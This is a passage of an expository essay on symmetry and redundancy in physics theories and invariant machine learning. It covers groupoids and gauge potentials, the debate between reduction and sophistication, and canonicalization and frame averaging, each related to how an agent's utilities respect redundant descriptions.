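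A functor that meets all three conditions forgets nothing, and the two categories are then equivalent. This definition of equivalence does not require continuity. The rod with identical ends has two labellings for each position and one way to match them, so its groupoid is equivalent to its quotient, even though there is no continuous way to choose a labelling for every position.

*Understanding Gauge* (Weatherall 2015) uses the classification to compare theories. One theory has more structure than another, relative to a given functor from the first to the second, if that functor forgets structure. The paper applies this to electromagnetism on flat spacetime. The objects of one category are potentials A, and the objects of the other are fields F. The arrows in both are transformations of spacetime, such as shifts and rotations, that carry one potential or field into another. The functor sends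 each potential to its field.

The potentials 0 and dλ, where λ is not constant, both have the field F = 0. A full functor would need an arrow from 0 to dλ that maps to the identity arrow on F = 0. No such arrow exists, because shifting or rotating the zero potential leaves it zero, so the functor is not full. It meets the other two conditions, so it forgets only structure, and the version with potentials has more structure than the version with fields.

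Whether a utility respects isomorphism also depends on the choice of arrows. A utility that is 1 when A = 0 and 0 otherwise respects isomorphism in the category of potentials, because it has the same value at both ends of every arrow. Yet it gives different values to two descriptions of the same field. To exclude it, we have to add the changes of description as arrows.

### Adding symmetries as arrows

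In *Symmetries as Isomorphisms*, Chen (2024) sets out a general procedure for this. Each arrow becomes a pair consisting of a smooth rearrangement of spacetime and a change of description that adds dλ to the potential. Bradley and Weatherall note that we can stipulate new isomorphisms only if they form a groupoid together with the old ones. For example, if a shift by 1 counts as an isomorphism, so must the shift by −1 that undoes it and the shift by 2 that results from applying it twice.

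Chen then compares the enlarged category of potentials with the category of fields. If spacetime is connected and has no holes, the two are equivalent. Otherwise, each of the three conditions can fail for a different reason:

- If spacetime is in two separate pieces, we can change the phase by a different constant in each. This alters no potential, but it is a different arrow from doing nothing, so the functor isn't faithful.
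- If spacetime has a hole that a loop can encircle, like the space around a solenoid, two potentials can have the same field with no change of description between them. The functor isn't full, and a utility that respects the arrows can still depend on the enclosed flux.
- If spacetime has a hole that a sphere can enclose, some fields don't come from any single potential, so the functor isn't essentially surjective.

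A change of phase that is constant over all of spacetime doesn't change any potential. Chen treats two changes of description as the same arrow if they differ only by such a constant. So if we consider only changes that keep spacetime fixed, each potential on a connected spacetime has just one arrow from itself to itself. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, keep these arrows separate, as they say physicists usually do. (James Nguyen, a philosopher of science, is not the Nguyen who answered Malaney and Weinstein.) Each potential then has a circle of arrows from itself to itself, one for every constant phase, and the functor to the classes of potentials forgets stuff. The extra arrows look like pure surplus, since they don't change the potential A.

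### Why the extra arrows matter for joining regions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that we need these arrows to build large regions out of small ones. For example, suppose we have two identical strips of paper whose top and bottom edges look alike, so that flipping a strip over its long axis changes nothing. We can tape the strips end to end into a loop, with or without a half-twist at each of the two joins. If exactly one join is twisted, the loop is a Möbius strip, which has only one side; otherwise it has two sides.

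The loops are made from the same strips and differ only in how the strips match at the joins. If we recorded the flip as doing nothing, there would be only one way to match two ends, and both kinds of loop would have the same description. An agent that wants a one-sided loop therefore has to keep track of the arrows as well as the strips. The ring around the solenoid works the same way, with constant phases in place of the flip.

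Nguyen and colleagues use a different example, a sphere around a magnetic monopole. No single smooth potential covers the sphere, so they use one potential, A1, everywhere except the south pole and another, A2, everywhere except the north pole. A change of description has to connect the two where they overlap. Its phase must make a whole number n of full turns in one trip around the equator, and n gives the monopole's charge. They conclude that if the theory of small regions had at most one arrow between any two potentials, we could build monopoles with only one value of n.

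That step is doubtful, because the integral of A1 − A2 around the equator already determines n, and multiplying the connecting phase by a constant doesn't change the number of turns. So this example shows that we need some arrows between different potentials, but not that we need several between the same two. The paper strips and the ring do show that we need several.

Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, accept that a full theory needs the extra arrows, but object that more arrows mean less structure. Suppose we represent compass directions with vectors in a plane that has no notion of length or angle. Any nonzero vector can stand for north, and any vector that isn't parallel to it can then stand for east. If the plane has lengths and angles, and we represent directions by vectors of length 1, only two vectors can stand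 for east once we have chosen north. The added structure removes some of the plane's symmetries, which leaves us fewer choices.

The same thing happens with the strips if we paint one edge of each red. A flip now makes a visible difference, so each strip has lost its extra arrow. But we can no longer make a Möbius strip with matching colours, because a red edge would have to meet an unpainted one. Bradley and Weatherall argue that removing the constant phases in electromagnetism amounts to marking a zero on the circle of possible phases at every point. No such marking is smooth over the whole sphere around a monopole. So the theory with fewer arrows fails because it has too much structure, which removes the puzzle of how something superfluous could be indispensable.

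This reply also agrees with Weatherall's correction to the earlier comparison of theories. *Understanding Gauge* also considered a third version of electromagnetism, in which the potential is a connection between the circles of phases at neighbouring points, and stated that the functor from this version to the fields forgets nothing. Weatherall's *Erratum* states that the functor forgets stuff, because turning all the circles by the same angle is an arrow that has no effect on the fields. Weatherall adds that the third version seems to have less structure than the fields.

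Bradley and Weatherall themselves raise a problem with counting arrows. We could stipulate that every model is isomorphic to itself in infinitely many ways, by "adding zero" once, twice and so on, and the theory would appear to lose structure although nothing had changed. Unlike these stipulated isomorphisms, the constant phases turn the circles and act on charged matter. If the model includes a wave ψ, an admissible utility can't depend on the overall phase of ψ.

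### Utilities that respect isomorphism

We can treat the real numbers as a category whose only arrows are identities. A utility U that respects isomorphism is a functor from the groupoid of descriptions to the real numbers. It sends each arrow from x to y to an arrow from U(x) to U(y), which exists only if U(x) = U(y). So U is constant on each isomorphism class, which is the condition for it to define a utility V on the quotient. U and V give the same expected value to any option that leads to each class with a given probability, so they rank all options, including gambles, the same way.

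For complete worlds, then, the groupoid allows no utilities that the quotient doesn't. They differ when an agent evaluates a world it has assembled from parts. For example, if a loop is made from two paper strips, the loop's class determines whether it has one side or two, but the classes of the two strips don't.

The stabilisers can also make a utility easier to write. Someone who likes symmetrical necklaces could value each description by the number of arrows from it to itself, which is 2 for BB and WW and 1 for BW and WB. The same utility exists on the quotient, but we would have to list its values by hand, because the three points don't show which necklaces are symmetrical.

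Chen points to a mathematical language that would enforce the condition automatically. In univalent foundations, an alternative to set theory, isomorphic objects are identical, and each isomorphism is a separate way of identifying them. A function can't assign different values to identical things. So if the shifts of the two-particle world were isomorphisms in this language, nobody could write down U = x1.

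### How much weight each class gets

An agent that doesn't know which necklace it will receive needs probabilities as well as values. Suppose a mixed necklace is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent could treat the three classes as equally likely, or it could weight each class by one over the size of its stabiliser and then divide by the total weight.

| Class | Value | Probability with equal weights | One over the stabiliser's size | Probability with these weights |
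|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both white | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The expected utility is 1/3 with equal weights and 1/2 with stabiliser weights. An agent offered a guaranteed 0.4 instead of a random necklace would accept in the first case and refuse in the second, although both calculations respect the redundancy and use the same utility function.

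The stabiliser weights here add up to 2. *Groupoidification Made Easy* (2008) calls this total the cardinality of the groupoid. It equals the number of descriptions divided by the number of transformations, 4/2, and can differ from the number of classes. In an example from *Higher categorical aspects of Hall Algebras*, a group of two elements acts on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 by swapping 1 and 3. There are two classes, but the cardinality is 3/2, because 2 has a stabiliser of size two, so its class has weight 1/2. The size of an orbit is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser, so stabiliser weights give the same probabilities as choosing evenly among the original descriptions.

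Stabiliser weights are more robust than an even choice among descriptions, however. Suppose a model lists the all-black necklace twice, as BB and BB′, with arrows that match the two copies. Choosing evenly among the five descriptions now gives a mixed necklace with probability 2/5. The stabiliser weights still give 1/2, because each copy still has two arrows to itself. Equal class weights don't change either, since there are still three classes, so this example gives no reason to prefer stabiliser weights over equal class weights.

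The right weighting depends on how the necklaces come about, which the redundancy doesn't specify. If someone picks each bead by tossing a fair coin, half of the necklaces are mixed. If a shop stocks the three designs in equal numbers, a third are mixed. If each bead is black with probability 0.9, 18 percent are mixed, which matches neither weighting. Equal weights can also occur in physics: if two photons share two possible states, and all their joint states are equally likely, they are in different states a third of the time.

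The choice between the two weightings hardly matters for long necklaces. With 20 beads and all rotations as the redundancy, there are 52,488 classes, and only 111 of them contain symmetrical necklaces, meaning ones that some rotation short of a full turn leaves unchanged. The two weightings differ by about a tenth of a percentage point in the total probability they give to symmetrical necklaces, which would matter only to an agent that cared a great deal about them.

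## Reduction against sophistication, 2016 to 2026

For complete worlds, a groupoid allows the same utilities as a quotient, so an agent's designer might treat the choice between them as a matter of notation. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether the choice is more than notational. In 2016 Weatherall proposed adding symmetries to a theory as extra isomorphisms, and in *Sophistication about Symmetries* (2019) Dewar developed the idea into a general alternative to reduction.

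### Left and right gloves

Dewar's main example is a theory of worlds that contain nothing but gloves. The theory has two properties, left and right, and its two axioms are that every glove is left or right and that no glove is both. If we swap the words "left" and "right" in every description, each permitted description becomes another permitted one. For example, a description of two left gloves and one right glove becomes a description of two right gloves and one left glove. Suppose we have decided that this swap changes nothing real.

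The reduced theory has only the relation "same hand as", called "matches" here. Its first three axioms state that every glove matches itself, that if a matches b then b matches a, and that if a matches b and b matches c then a matches c. The fourth states that if a doesn't match b and b doesn't match c, then a matches c, so there are at most two kinds of glove.

The sophisticated theory keeps the original axioms but changes the mathematical objects they describe. Each description consists of a set of gloves, two labels, and a rule that assigns labels to the gloves. An isomorphism pairs the gloves in one description with those in another, and pairs the labels in either of the two possible ways, so that paired gloves have paired labels. "All the gloves match" has the same truth value whichever label we call left, but "Some glove is left" has no truth value until we choose one.

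An agent might want as many right-handed gloves as possible. If a collection has five gloves in one class and one in the other, the number of right-handed gloves is 5 or 1, depending on which class we call right-handed. This utility is undefined in the reduced theory and inadmissible in the sophisticated one. The size of the larger class is 5 either way, so both theories allow it as a utility. Both allow exactly the utilities that depend only on the two class sizes, regardless of their order.

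Gauge fixing can turn the first utility into the second. If we always call the larger class right-handed, the number of right-handed gloves is the size of the larger class. But, as with the two particles, another rule can reverse the agent's preferences. If we always call the smaller class right-handed, the agent prefers three gloves of each kind to a split of five and one. Averaging over the two ways of naming the classes makes the agent indifferent between collections of the same size.

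Someone with a cold right hand could reasonably object that the number of right-handed gloves matters. Bradley and Weatherall point out that "left" and "right" may have established meanings outside the theory. If the model includes the hand, the agent can value the number of gloves that fit it, which is invariant. They also mention the Kantian view that even a glove alone in the universe is definitely left or right. Someone who holds this view should not treat the swap as a redundancy.

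### Why keep the labels?

Dewar's first argument for sophistication is that reduced theories can be hard to find. In electromagnetism on a region with holes, the holonomies distinguish all the orbits. But a theory of holonomies also needs equations whose solutions correspond to exactly the permitted potentials. Dewar considers it an open question whether anyone can write such equations in closed form.

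The second argument concerns explanation, and three gloves illustrate it. If we record only which pairs match, there are eight ways to answer yes or no for the three pairs, but only four are possible. The reduced theory needs its axioms to rule out the other four. If we instead give each glove one of two labels, there are again eight ways to do it, all of them possible. These eight labelings form four pairs, and the labelings in each pair differ only by swapping the two labels. Matching gloves are then defined as gloves with the same label, and the axioms about matching follow from that definition.

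Similarly, if we define a static electric field from the gradient of a potential, it can't circulate around a loop, because no gradient does. A theory that contains only the field needs an extra equation to exclude circulating fields. An agent that imagines outcomes by filling in labels or potentials therefore has fewer conditions to check than one that fills in matches or field values.

How much this matters is debatable. Bradley (2023) notes in *The Representational Role of Sophisticated Theories* that the reduced theory has its own explanatory advantage, because the equivalence of swapped descriptions follows from its ontology, whereas the sophisticated theory may have to stipulate it. Dewar thinks that the two theories agree about what structures exist, and that whether they are really equivalent depends on how seriously one takes such differences in explanation.

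### Internal and external sophistication

We can make related descriptions isomorphic in two ways. *External* sophistication keeps the old descriptions and declares the symmetries to be isomorphisms. For the gloves, we still write "left" and "right" but allow an isomorphism to swap them. *Internal* sophistication constructs new mathematical objects, such as the descriptions with two unnamed labels, whose own structure gives them the right isomorphisms. *Same-diff?* (2021) describes the internal approach as specifying relations that the symmetries leave unchanged.

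For example, adding the same constant to a static electric potential everywhere changes nothing real. In the external version, the potential is still an ordinary number, and we declare that adding a constant is an isomorphism. In the internal version, the potential's values are points on a line that has distances and a direction but no zero.

Both versions are easy to construct in this case, but in others the external one is often much easier. In electromagnetism we only need to declare that A and A + dλ are isomorphic. The internal version uses a connection between the circles of phases at neighbouring points, and Dewar thinks it is not at all obvious that this is the structure that changes of description preserve.

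Dewar accepts that left and right gloves are different kinds of glove, so each world still has two classes, but denies that there is a fact about which class in one world matches which class in another. Once we match one class from each world, the two remaining classes must also match each other.

### Permission to merge, or a reason to investigate?

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Møller-Nielsen distinguished two views of how to treat descriptions related by a symmetry. On the interpretational view, we may treat them as the same situation even if we can't yet explain what they have in common. On the motivational view, the symmetry is a reason to look for such an explanation, and we shouldn't treat the descriptions as equivalent until we have found it. External sophistication appears to support the interpretational view, since we can carry it out without having that explanation.

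Niels Martens and James Read objected in 2020 that external sophistication is too easy. As Bradley and Weatherall report the objection, the approach stipulates which maps preserve structure without independently describing that structure.

In *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, Jacobs (2022) replies that external sophistication does determine what is real. On Jacobs's criterion, accepting a theory commits someone to whatever can be defined from its structure. A theorem by Thomas Barrett implies that any relation left unchanged by all the isomorphisms is definable in the relevant sense. Internal and external versions of a theory have the same isomorphisms, so they have the same commitments. Accepting the glove theory, for example, commits someone to the relation "same hand as" but not to the property "right-handed". The theorem covers ordinary properties and relations, and Jacobs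 acknowledges that extending it to the mathematics of field theories needs further work.

Jacobs nevertheless rejects external sophistication because it only lets us test quantities we have already thought of. To explain the Aharonov–Bohm fringes, for instance, we would have to think of holonomies before we could check that they are invariant. Jacobs also argues that what the world contains explains why two descriptions are equivalent, and that the external approach reverses this order of explanation. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, Jacobs wants theories to describe physical structure without relying on arbitrary coordinates that have no effect on anything.

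A designer who has only the external version faces the same difficulty when writing a utility. They can easily test a proposal by swapping the labels and checking whether the value changes, but the test doesn't generate proposals. For gloves, the class sizes are easy to think of, whereas someone testing functions of A at single points could reject one after another without ever thinking of loops.

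Even the interpretational view needs some limit on which symmetries count. In Dewar's example, we add any term to the electromagnetic potential and adjust the charges and currents to fit. This turns solutions of Maxwell's equations into solutions, but it is best understood as a real change. Dewar attributes the problem to the theory being incomplete, since it has no equations for the charged matter. If so, a symmetry of an incomplete model is not enough to justify merging the descriptions it relates, and agents' models are usually incomplete.

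The motivational view is therefore safer when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A designer can still use external sophistication provisionally, because sophistication is easier to undo than quotienting, as Fletcher noted.

### Reference gloves and separate boxes

Bradley gives a different reason for keeping the labels: they help us represent observers and parts of larger worlds. Bradley distinguishes a theory's theoretical structure, which its isomorphisms preserve, from auxiliary structure, which the descriptions contain but the isomorphisms need not preserve. In the sophisticated glove theory, the matching relation is theoretical and the labels "left" and "right" are auxiliary.

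A description in which all the gloves are left-handed is isomorphic to one in which the same number of gloves are all right-handed, so both can represent a world where all the gloves match. But we can also add a left-handed reference glove to each description. The original gloves then all match it in the first description, and none match it in the second. The two descriptions now represent different relations between the original gloves and something outside the collection.

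In the reduced theory, the two descriptions become a single model. We can add a glove that matches the others or one that doesn't, but we can't fix the new glove first and then compare the two original collections with it. To express the difference between them, we need a larger model that includes both collections and whether they match.

This matters when an agent combines parts. Suppose an agent wants complete pairs of gloves and has two boxes, one containing two gloves and the other three. Within each box, all the gloves fit the same hand. The agent has no pairs if both boxes hold gloves for the same hand, and two pairs if they hold gloves for opposite hands. The reduced descriptions of the boxes don't determine which is the case. If the gloves in the first box are labeled "left" and those in the second "right", the agent can calculate that there are two pairs.

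This works only if the labels on the two boxes follow the same standard. If two people labelled the boxes separately, they might have used different names for the same kind of glove. Someone still has to compare a glove from each box, or compare both with a reference glove. Keeping the labels lets the agent store the result conveniently, but doesn't replace the comparison.

### Is there really a difference?

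*What is this sophistication thing anyway?* (March and Read, 2025) defines reduction and sophistication as relations between an original theory, a new theory, a map from the first to the second, and a set of symmetries of the first. As Bradley and Weatherall explain it, the map sends each symmetry to an identity in reduction, and to an isomorphism between models in sophistication. In the glove example, two left gloves and one right glove become the same model as the swapped version in the reduced theory. In the sophisticated theory, the two become different but isomorphic models.

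Bradley and Weatherall deny that reduction and internal sophistication differ in any important way in field theories such as electromagnetism and general relativity. The difference is clear in the theory of gloves because its axioms are written in formal logic. Reduction replaces the axioms, while sophistication keeps them and changes the objects they describe. Physicists usually specify a field theory by giving a class of mathematical objects and the maps that count as isomorphisms between them instead. They remove surplus structure by defining new objects with less structure, and that description fits both strategies.

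Having many isomorphic models doesn't show that a theory is sophisticated, because the reduced glove theory has them too. If gloves a and b match and c doesn't, exchanging the roles of b and c gives an isomorphic model in which a and c match, but nobody would conclude that the theory needs further reduction. We can make isomorphic models of general relativity in the same way, by moving the points of spacetime around and carrying the fields along with them. Bradley and Weatherall therefore think that general relativity is more like a reduced theory, although discussions of it inspired the term "sophistication".

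Bradley and Weatherall also object to March and Read's use of relations. They argue that a relation to another theory cannot solve the problem, because whether a theory has a problematic symmetry depends on that theory, perhaps together with what it represents. This seems too quick, because we can describe a repair by comparing the repaired thing with the original, even if the fault was entirely in the original. But such a comparison doesn't show that the original needed repair, or which of two repairs is better. Bradley and Weatherall think practical considerations should guide that choice. In the accepted version of the paper, which appeared online in May 2026, they still deny that there is an important difference.

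### When a symmetry can stay in the background

In *Making Symmetry Explicit*, Gomes asks when physicists can ignore a symmetry in practice. The proposed answer divides each model into a background B, which the formulation keeps the same in every model, and contents φ, which vary. An automorphism of B is a transformation that preserves all of B's structure, and Aut(B) is the group of these transformations. If S is the group of symmetries of the laws, a theory is *background-relative sophisticated* for S exactly when

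S ⊆ Aut(B),

which means that every symmetry in S is an automorphism of the background.

On a globe, for example, the background is a round sphere and the contents are the continents. Rotating the globe moves the continents but preserves the sphere, and nobody thinks this creates a different geography. For the gloves, the swap is an automorphism if the background includes only two unnamed labels, but not if it includes the names "left" and "right".

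If we could choose any background B, we could satisfy the definition trivially. Gomes therefore requires B to be what physicists actually hold fixed in a given formulation and need to hold fixed for their work with it.

To test the definition, Gomes examined standard textbooks and lecture notes, thirteen of which the paper names. Gomes checked whether the symmetry appears prominently in the index and chapter headings, whether derivations use it as a separate step, whether the text introduces tools such as gauge fixing or constraints, and whether it uses the symmetry to explain why some simpler line of reasoning fails.

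| Formulation | What stays fixed | Are the symmetries automorphisms of it? | Do textbooks handle them openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity in its usual form | A smooth spacetime with no fixed distances | Yes | Rarely |
| Weak gravity as a small change to flat spacetime | Flat spacetime | Not in general | Yes |
| General relativity as space changing over time | A division of spacetime into moments | Only those that preserve the division | Yes |
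| Gauge theories with connections | The internal spaces at all points and how they fit together | Yes | Rarely |
| Gauge theories with potentials | A region and the space of potentials on it | No | Yes |

The second row shows why the background matters. Physicists often describe a gravitational wave as a small quantity h added to the geometry of flat spacetime. A slight relabelling of the points changes h without changing the wave, but most relabellings don't preserve the flat geometry. Physicists must then check which features of h are real, for example when they count the two independent forms a gravitational wave can take. A utility that depended on a single component of h could easily depend on surplus structure.

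The definition fits the textbooks well, but the survey is limited evidence because Gomes chose the books, reports no counts, and judged what each formulation holds fixed. In the third row, rearranging the points within each moment preserves the division. The standard equations include constraints both for these rearrangements and for changes to the division, so the presence of constraints doesn't distinguish the two cases.

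Even when a symmetry is an automorphism of the background, physicists have to handle it explicitly when they superpose models or join regions. This is because working up to isomorphism does not give them enough invariant quantities to tell when two models are not isomorphic, or a way to match the parts of non-isomorphic models.

For instance, suppose space has only two points and two geometries are equally likely, one with curvatures 0 and 4 at the points and the other with curvatures 1 and 3. If we list the points in that order, the expected curvature at the first point is 0.5. If we list the second geometry's points the other way round, it is 1.5. The expected total curvature is 4 either way.

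"The curvature here" has an invariant meaning only if we identify "here" by some feature, such as the value of a particular field. Gomes argues, but does not prove, that every quantity that is both local and invariant seems to need such an identification.

### Does the same thing fare better in another world?

An agent needs only a utility function on the quotient to evaluate complete worlds, so it can judge one world better than another without deciding which of their parts correspond.

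A claim that the same thing fares better in one world than in another may need such a decision. Suppose one globe shows today's continents and another shows Pangaea, the ancient supercontinent. We can turn either globe without changing its geography, so the globes alone don't determine which point on the second corresponds to Paris on the first. We have to choose what to hold fixed, and different choices match Paris to different points.

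The two-particle world has the same difficulty. Suppose d = 3 in one outcome and d = 5 in the other, and we want to know how far particle 1 moves between them. If we match places using particle 1, it doesn't move. If we use the midpoint, it is one unit further left in the second outcome, and if we use particle 2, it is two units further left. An agent's penalty for displacing particle 1 would therefore be 0, 1 or 2 depending on how we match places, although the choice changes neither outcome.

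Gomes uses the term "equilocality relation" for a rule that matches places in different models, and requires the rule to meet two conditions. First, matching model 1 with model 2, and then model 2 with model 3, must give the same result as matching model 1 with model 3 directly. Second, if model 2 is a redescription of model 1 by some transformation g, the rule must match them by g.

A gauge fixing gives such a rule. We move each model to its chosen representative and count two places as the same if they end up at the same point. In the example, matching by particle 1 corresponds to the gauge x1 = 0. The matching depends on the gauge, but not on how we originally described either outcome.

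The way we match kinds of object between worlds can reverse an agent's choice, even when every world has an invariant description. Suppose a collection has five gloves of one kind and one of the other, and the agent must replace it with one of two collections of entirely new gloves. Option B has four of one kind and two of the other, and option C has three of each. The agent wants to minimise the largest loss in either kind. In option C, the kind with five gloves loses two under either matching. In option B, it loses one if we match it with the new kind that has four gloves, and three if we match it with the kind that has two. The agent therefore chooses B under the first matching and C under the second.

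We could adopt a rule that always matches the larger class with the larger class. But the choice of rule is then part of the agent's values and no longer just a way of describing the worlds.

For some worlds, there is also no rule that meets both conditions. If we describe a collection only by its numbers of left and right gloves, swapping left and right leaves a collection with three of each unchanged. When we match this collection with itself, the first condition requires left to be matched with left and right with right. But the collection is also its own swapped version, so the second condition requires left to be matched with right. Gomes's construction applies only where no transformation except the identity leaves a model unchanged, and even there a single gauge may not cover all the models.

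In everyday decisions the agent may have a better way to match things, because all its options start from the same present. If a glove is in a drawer now, the agent can follow it through each possible future and compare what happens to it. This doesn't help with gloves that don't exist yet, or with possible worlds that share no past. It may not help with places either. If only d is real, the agent can follow particle 1 into both outcomes, but there is still no fact about whether it ends up in the same place in both.

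## Invariant features, canonicalization and averaging in machine learning, 2017 to 2026

Most of the examples so far use a utility function written as a formula. A neural network can instead learn a function from data, and its inputs are often redundant descriptions too. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of a molecule described by its atoms' coordinates. Rotating the molecule changes the coordinates but not the energy, yet an ordinary network has to learn the same pattern again for each orientation.

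ReLU, one of the most common operations in neural networks, breaks rotational symmetry. It replaces every negative number with zero, so it leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged but turns (−1, −1), the same vector after a half turn, into (0, 0). Engineers can make a network approximately invariant by training it on many rotated copies of each example (data augmentation). For exact invariance, they use versions of physicists' strategies, and in machine learning we can measure the drawbacks.

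### How the algorithms work

The simplest approach is to compute invariant features and give the network only those. Three labelled points in a plane at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) have distances of 3, 4 and 5 between them, and shifting or rotating the triangle doesn't change these distances. This is a form of quotienting, and it works only if the features distinguish all the orbits. The mirror image of the triangle has the same three distances, so a network that receives only distances can't learn a function that depends on handedness.

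Canonicalization is gauge fixing. The algorithm calculates a transformation from the input, uses it to move the input to a standard pose, and runs an ordinary network on the result. If the output has a direction, as a force does, the algorithm then rotates it back.

Group averaging runs the network on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs. This takes little compute for the four quarter turns of an image. But if the input is a list of 100 points whose order doesn't matter, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ copies.

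Omri Puny and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2021, called frame averaging. A frame is a rule that assigns each input x a set F(x) of transformations, usually a small one. The algorithm applies the inverse of each transformation in F(x) to x, runs the network on each result, and averages the outputs. The rule has to satisfy

F(gx) = gF(x) for every transformation g,

so if we transform the input by g, every member h of the set becomes gh. The average is then invariant, because undoing gh on gx gives the same pose as undoing h on x. A frame with one member is a canonicalization, and a frame that contains the whole group gives the full average.

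Engineers can also build the symmetry into every layer. Deep Sets, which Manzil Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this for lists whose order doesn't matter. It computes

ρ(Φ(x₁) + Φ(x₂) + … + Φ(xₙ)),

where Φ and ρ are ordinary networks. For example, if Φ(x) is the pair (x, x²), the numbers 1, 2 and 4 give the sum (7, 21) in any order. For rotations, an architecture called Vector Neurons processes lists of vectors. Its linear layers only add multiples of vectors together, and its replacement for ReLU decides how to change a vector by looking at inner products, which rotations preserve. Each layer is equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The last step can take lengths or inner products to get an invariant number. This resembles sophistication, since the coordinates stay in the model but only operations that respect the symmetry can act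 on them.

*Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (Siegel, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares how many parameters different networks need to approximate an invariant function to within ε. For n points in three dimensions and functions with a bounded rate of change, the number for ReLU networks generally grows like (1/ε)^(3n/2). If the function is also invariant under shifts, rotations and reflections, the exponent falls to (3n − 6)/2, because these transformations have six dimensions. Ordinary ReLU networks and an invariant architecture based on frames both achieve this lower exponent. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the practical differences between the two come from training and from how much data a network needs. Their comparison ignores constant factors, which could still matter at realistic sizes.

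### Aligning a cloud of points to its principal axes

A popular way to canonicalize a cloud of points is to move its centre to the origin and rotate it until the direction in which the points are most spread out lies along the x-axis. The next most spread-out direction goes along the y-axis, and so on. This procedure, principal component analysis (PCA), has two weaknesses.

The first is that it finds a line but doesn't determine which end of the cloud should point in the positive direction. One remedy is to choose the direction that makes the sum of the cubed coordinates positive. Suppose three labelled beads on a rod are at −1.99, −0.02 and 2.01. The cubes add up to about 0.24, so the rule leaves the rod as it is. If we move the beads slightly, to −2.01, 0.02 and 1.99, the cubes add up to about −0.24 and the rule turns the rod around, which puts bead 1 at +2.01. A utility equal to the position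 of bead 1 would jump by 4, although no bead moved more than 0.04.

Ties between the axes cause another kind of jump. Suppose point 1 is at (a, 0) and three other labelled points are at (−a, 0), (0, b) and (0, −b). If a is slightly larger than b, the cloud is most spread out horizontally and point 1 stays on the x-axis. If b is slightly larger, the algorithm turns the cloud by 90 degrees and point 1 ends up on the y-axis. When a and b are both close to 1, the square of point 1's x-coordinate jumps from about 1 to 0 as b passes a.

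Averaging over both directions of the axis removes the jump for the beads, but it also makes bead 1's average position zero for every arrangement. Averaging doesn't help with the tie, because the squared coordinate is the same in both directions.

### When every small frame causes jumps

Some redundancies have continuous canonicalizations. We can sort a list of numbers, move a cloud's centre to the origin, or rotate a single point about the origin until it lies on the positive x-axis. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, show that these are favourable cases. They first prove that a canonicalization keeps every continuous function continuous if and only if the canonicalization is itself continuous. They then prove that no continuous canonicalization exists for rotations of n labelled points in d dimensions about the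 origin, if n ≥ d ≥ 2. With fewer points than dimensions, one does exist. (Singer's theorem is the corresponding result for gauge fields.)

Canonicalization can be discontinuous even for two points in a plane. Suppose the rule rotates the whole arrangement so that point 1 lies on the positive x-axis, and point 2 starts at (0, 1). If point 1 moves from (0.01, 0) through the origin to (−0.01, 0), the rule now rotates the arrangement by 180 degrees, and the canonical position of point 2 jumps from (0, 1) to (0, −1).

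Using several poses instead of one often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a finite group acts continuously on a metric space of inputs, and the inputs that only the identity leaves unchanged form a connected space. Dym and colleagues prove that if a frame keeps every continuous function continuous on this connected space, the frame must contain the whole group. Continuity prevents the set F(x) from changing as x moves a little, so F(x) is the same set F everywhere on the connected space. The condition F(gx) = gF(x) then becomes F = gF for every g, and the only nonempty set of transformations that satisfies this is the whole group.

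For n unordered points with at least two coordinates each, the frame therefore needs all n! orderings. Ten points would require 3,628,800 runs of the network. With only one coordinate, two points can't change places without coinciding, so the space splits into pieces, the assumption of connectedness fails, and sorting works.

The rod with identical ends also meets the conditions, because its angles form a connected circle and swapping the ends always changes the angle. So the only evenly weighted frame that preserves continuity is the one that uses both descriptions, and that frame turned the utility cos θ into zero.

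Rotations of a plane form an infinite group, so that argument doesn't apply to them. Dym and colleagues prove separately that no finite frame preserves continuity for two or more points. No fixed number of rotations is enough for every arrangement of the points, even if we exclude the one with every point at the origin. They conjecture that the same is true in higher dimensions.

### Weighted frames and adaptive poses

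Dym and colleagues' remedy resembles Singer's weighted combination of local rules, with weights that vary continuously with the input. For points in a plane, they rotate each point in turn onto the positive x-axis, run the network each time, and take a weighted average of the outputs. A point's weight depends on its distance from the origin divided by the largest such distance. The weight falls to zero before the point reaches the origin, where the point's direction would be undefined.

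For example, suppose the unnormalized weight is 0 for fractions up to 1/2 and rises linearly to 1 at 1. If two points are at distances 4 and 3, the fractions are 1 and 3/4, the unnormalized weights are 1 and 1/2, and the final weights are 2/3 and 1/3. As the second point moves inwards, its weight reaches zero at distance 2, so its pose drops out of the average before the point reaches the origin, where the pose would jump.

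This takes one run of the network per point. For lists of n distinct points with d coordinates, a similar method sorts the points along n(d − 1) different directions. For 100 points in a plane, it uses 100 orderings instead of all 100! possible orderings.

Dym and colleagues tested the idea by converting images of handwritten digits into clouds of 100 points in random order. They trained the same kind of network with each method. Without any invariance, it identified 25.5 percent of the digits. Sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous, raised this to 85.6 percent. The two weighted frames reached 88.4 and 88.7 percent with 25 sampled orderings per test image, but only 75.5 and 74.2 percent with one. Sampling 25 orderings from the whole group gave 22.6 percent. Full averaging preserves continuity in theory, but 25 of the 100! possible orderings are far too few to approximate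 the full average.

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) uses the network's own scores to choose a shape's orientation. To decide whether a shape is a chair, the algorithm rotates it to the orientation in which the network's score for "chair" is highest. It does the same for every other category, then picks the category with the highest score. Lin and Levie compare this to someone turning a sheet of paper to see whether the picture on it is a horse.

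A small change to the shape can still make the best orientation jump, but the highest score changes continuously. If the change alters the score in every orientation by less than ε, it alters the highest score by less than ε too. This condition holds for continuous networks and rotations of a cloud of bounded size. Lin and Levie also prove that the method can represent every continuous invariant function, since taking the maximum over orientations doesn't change a function that is already invariant.

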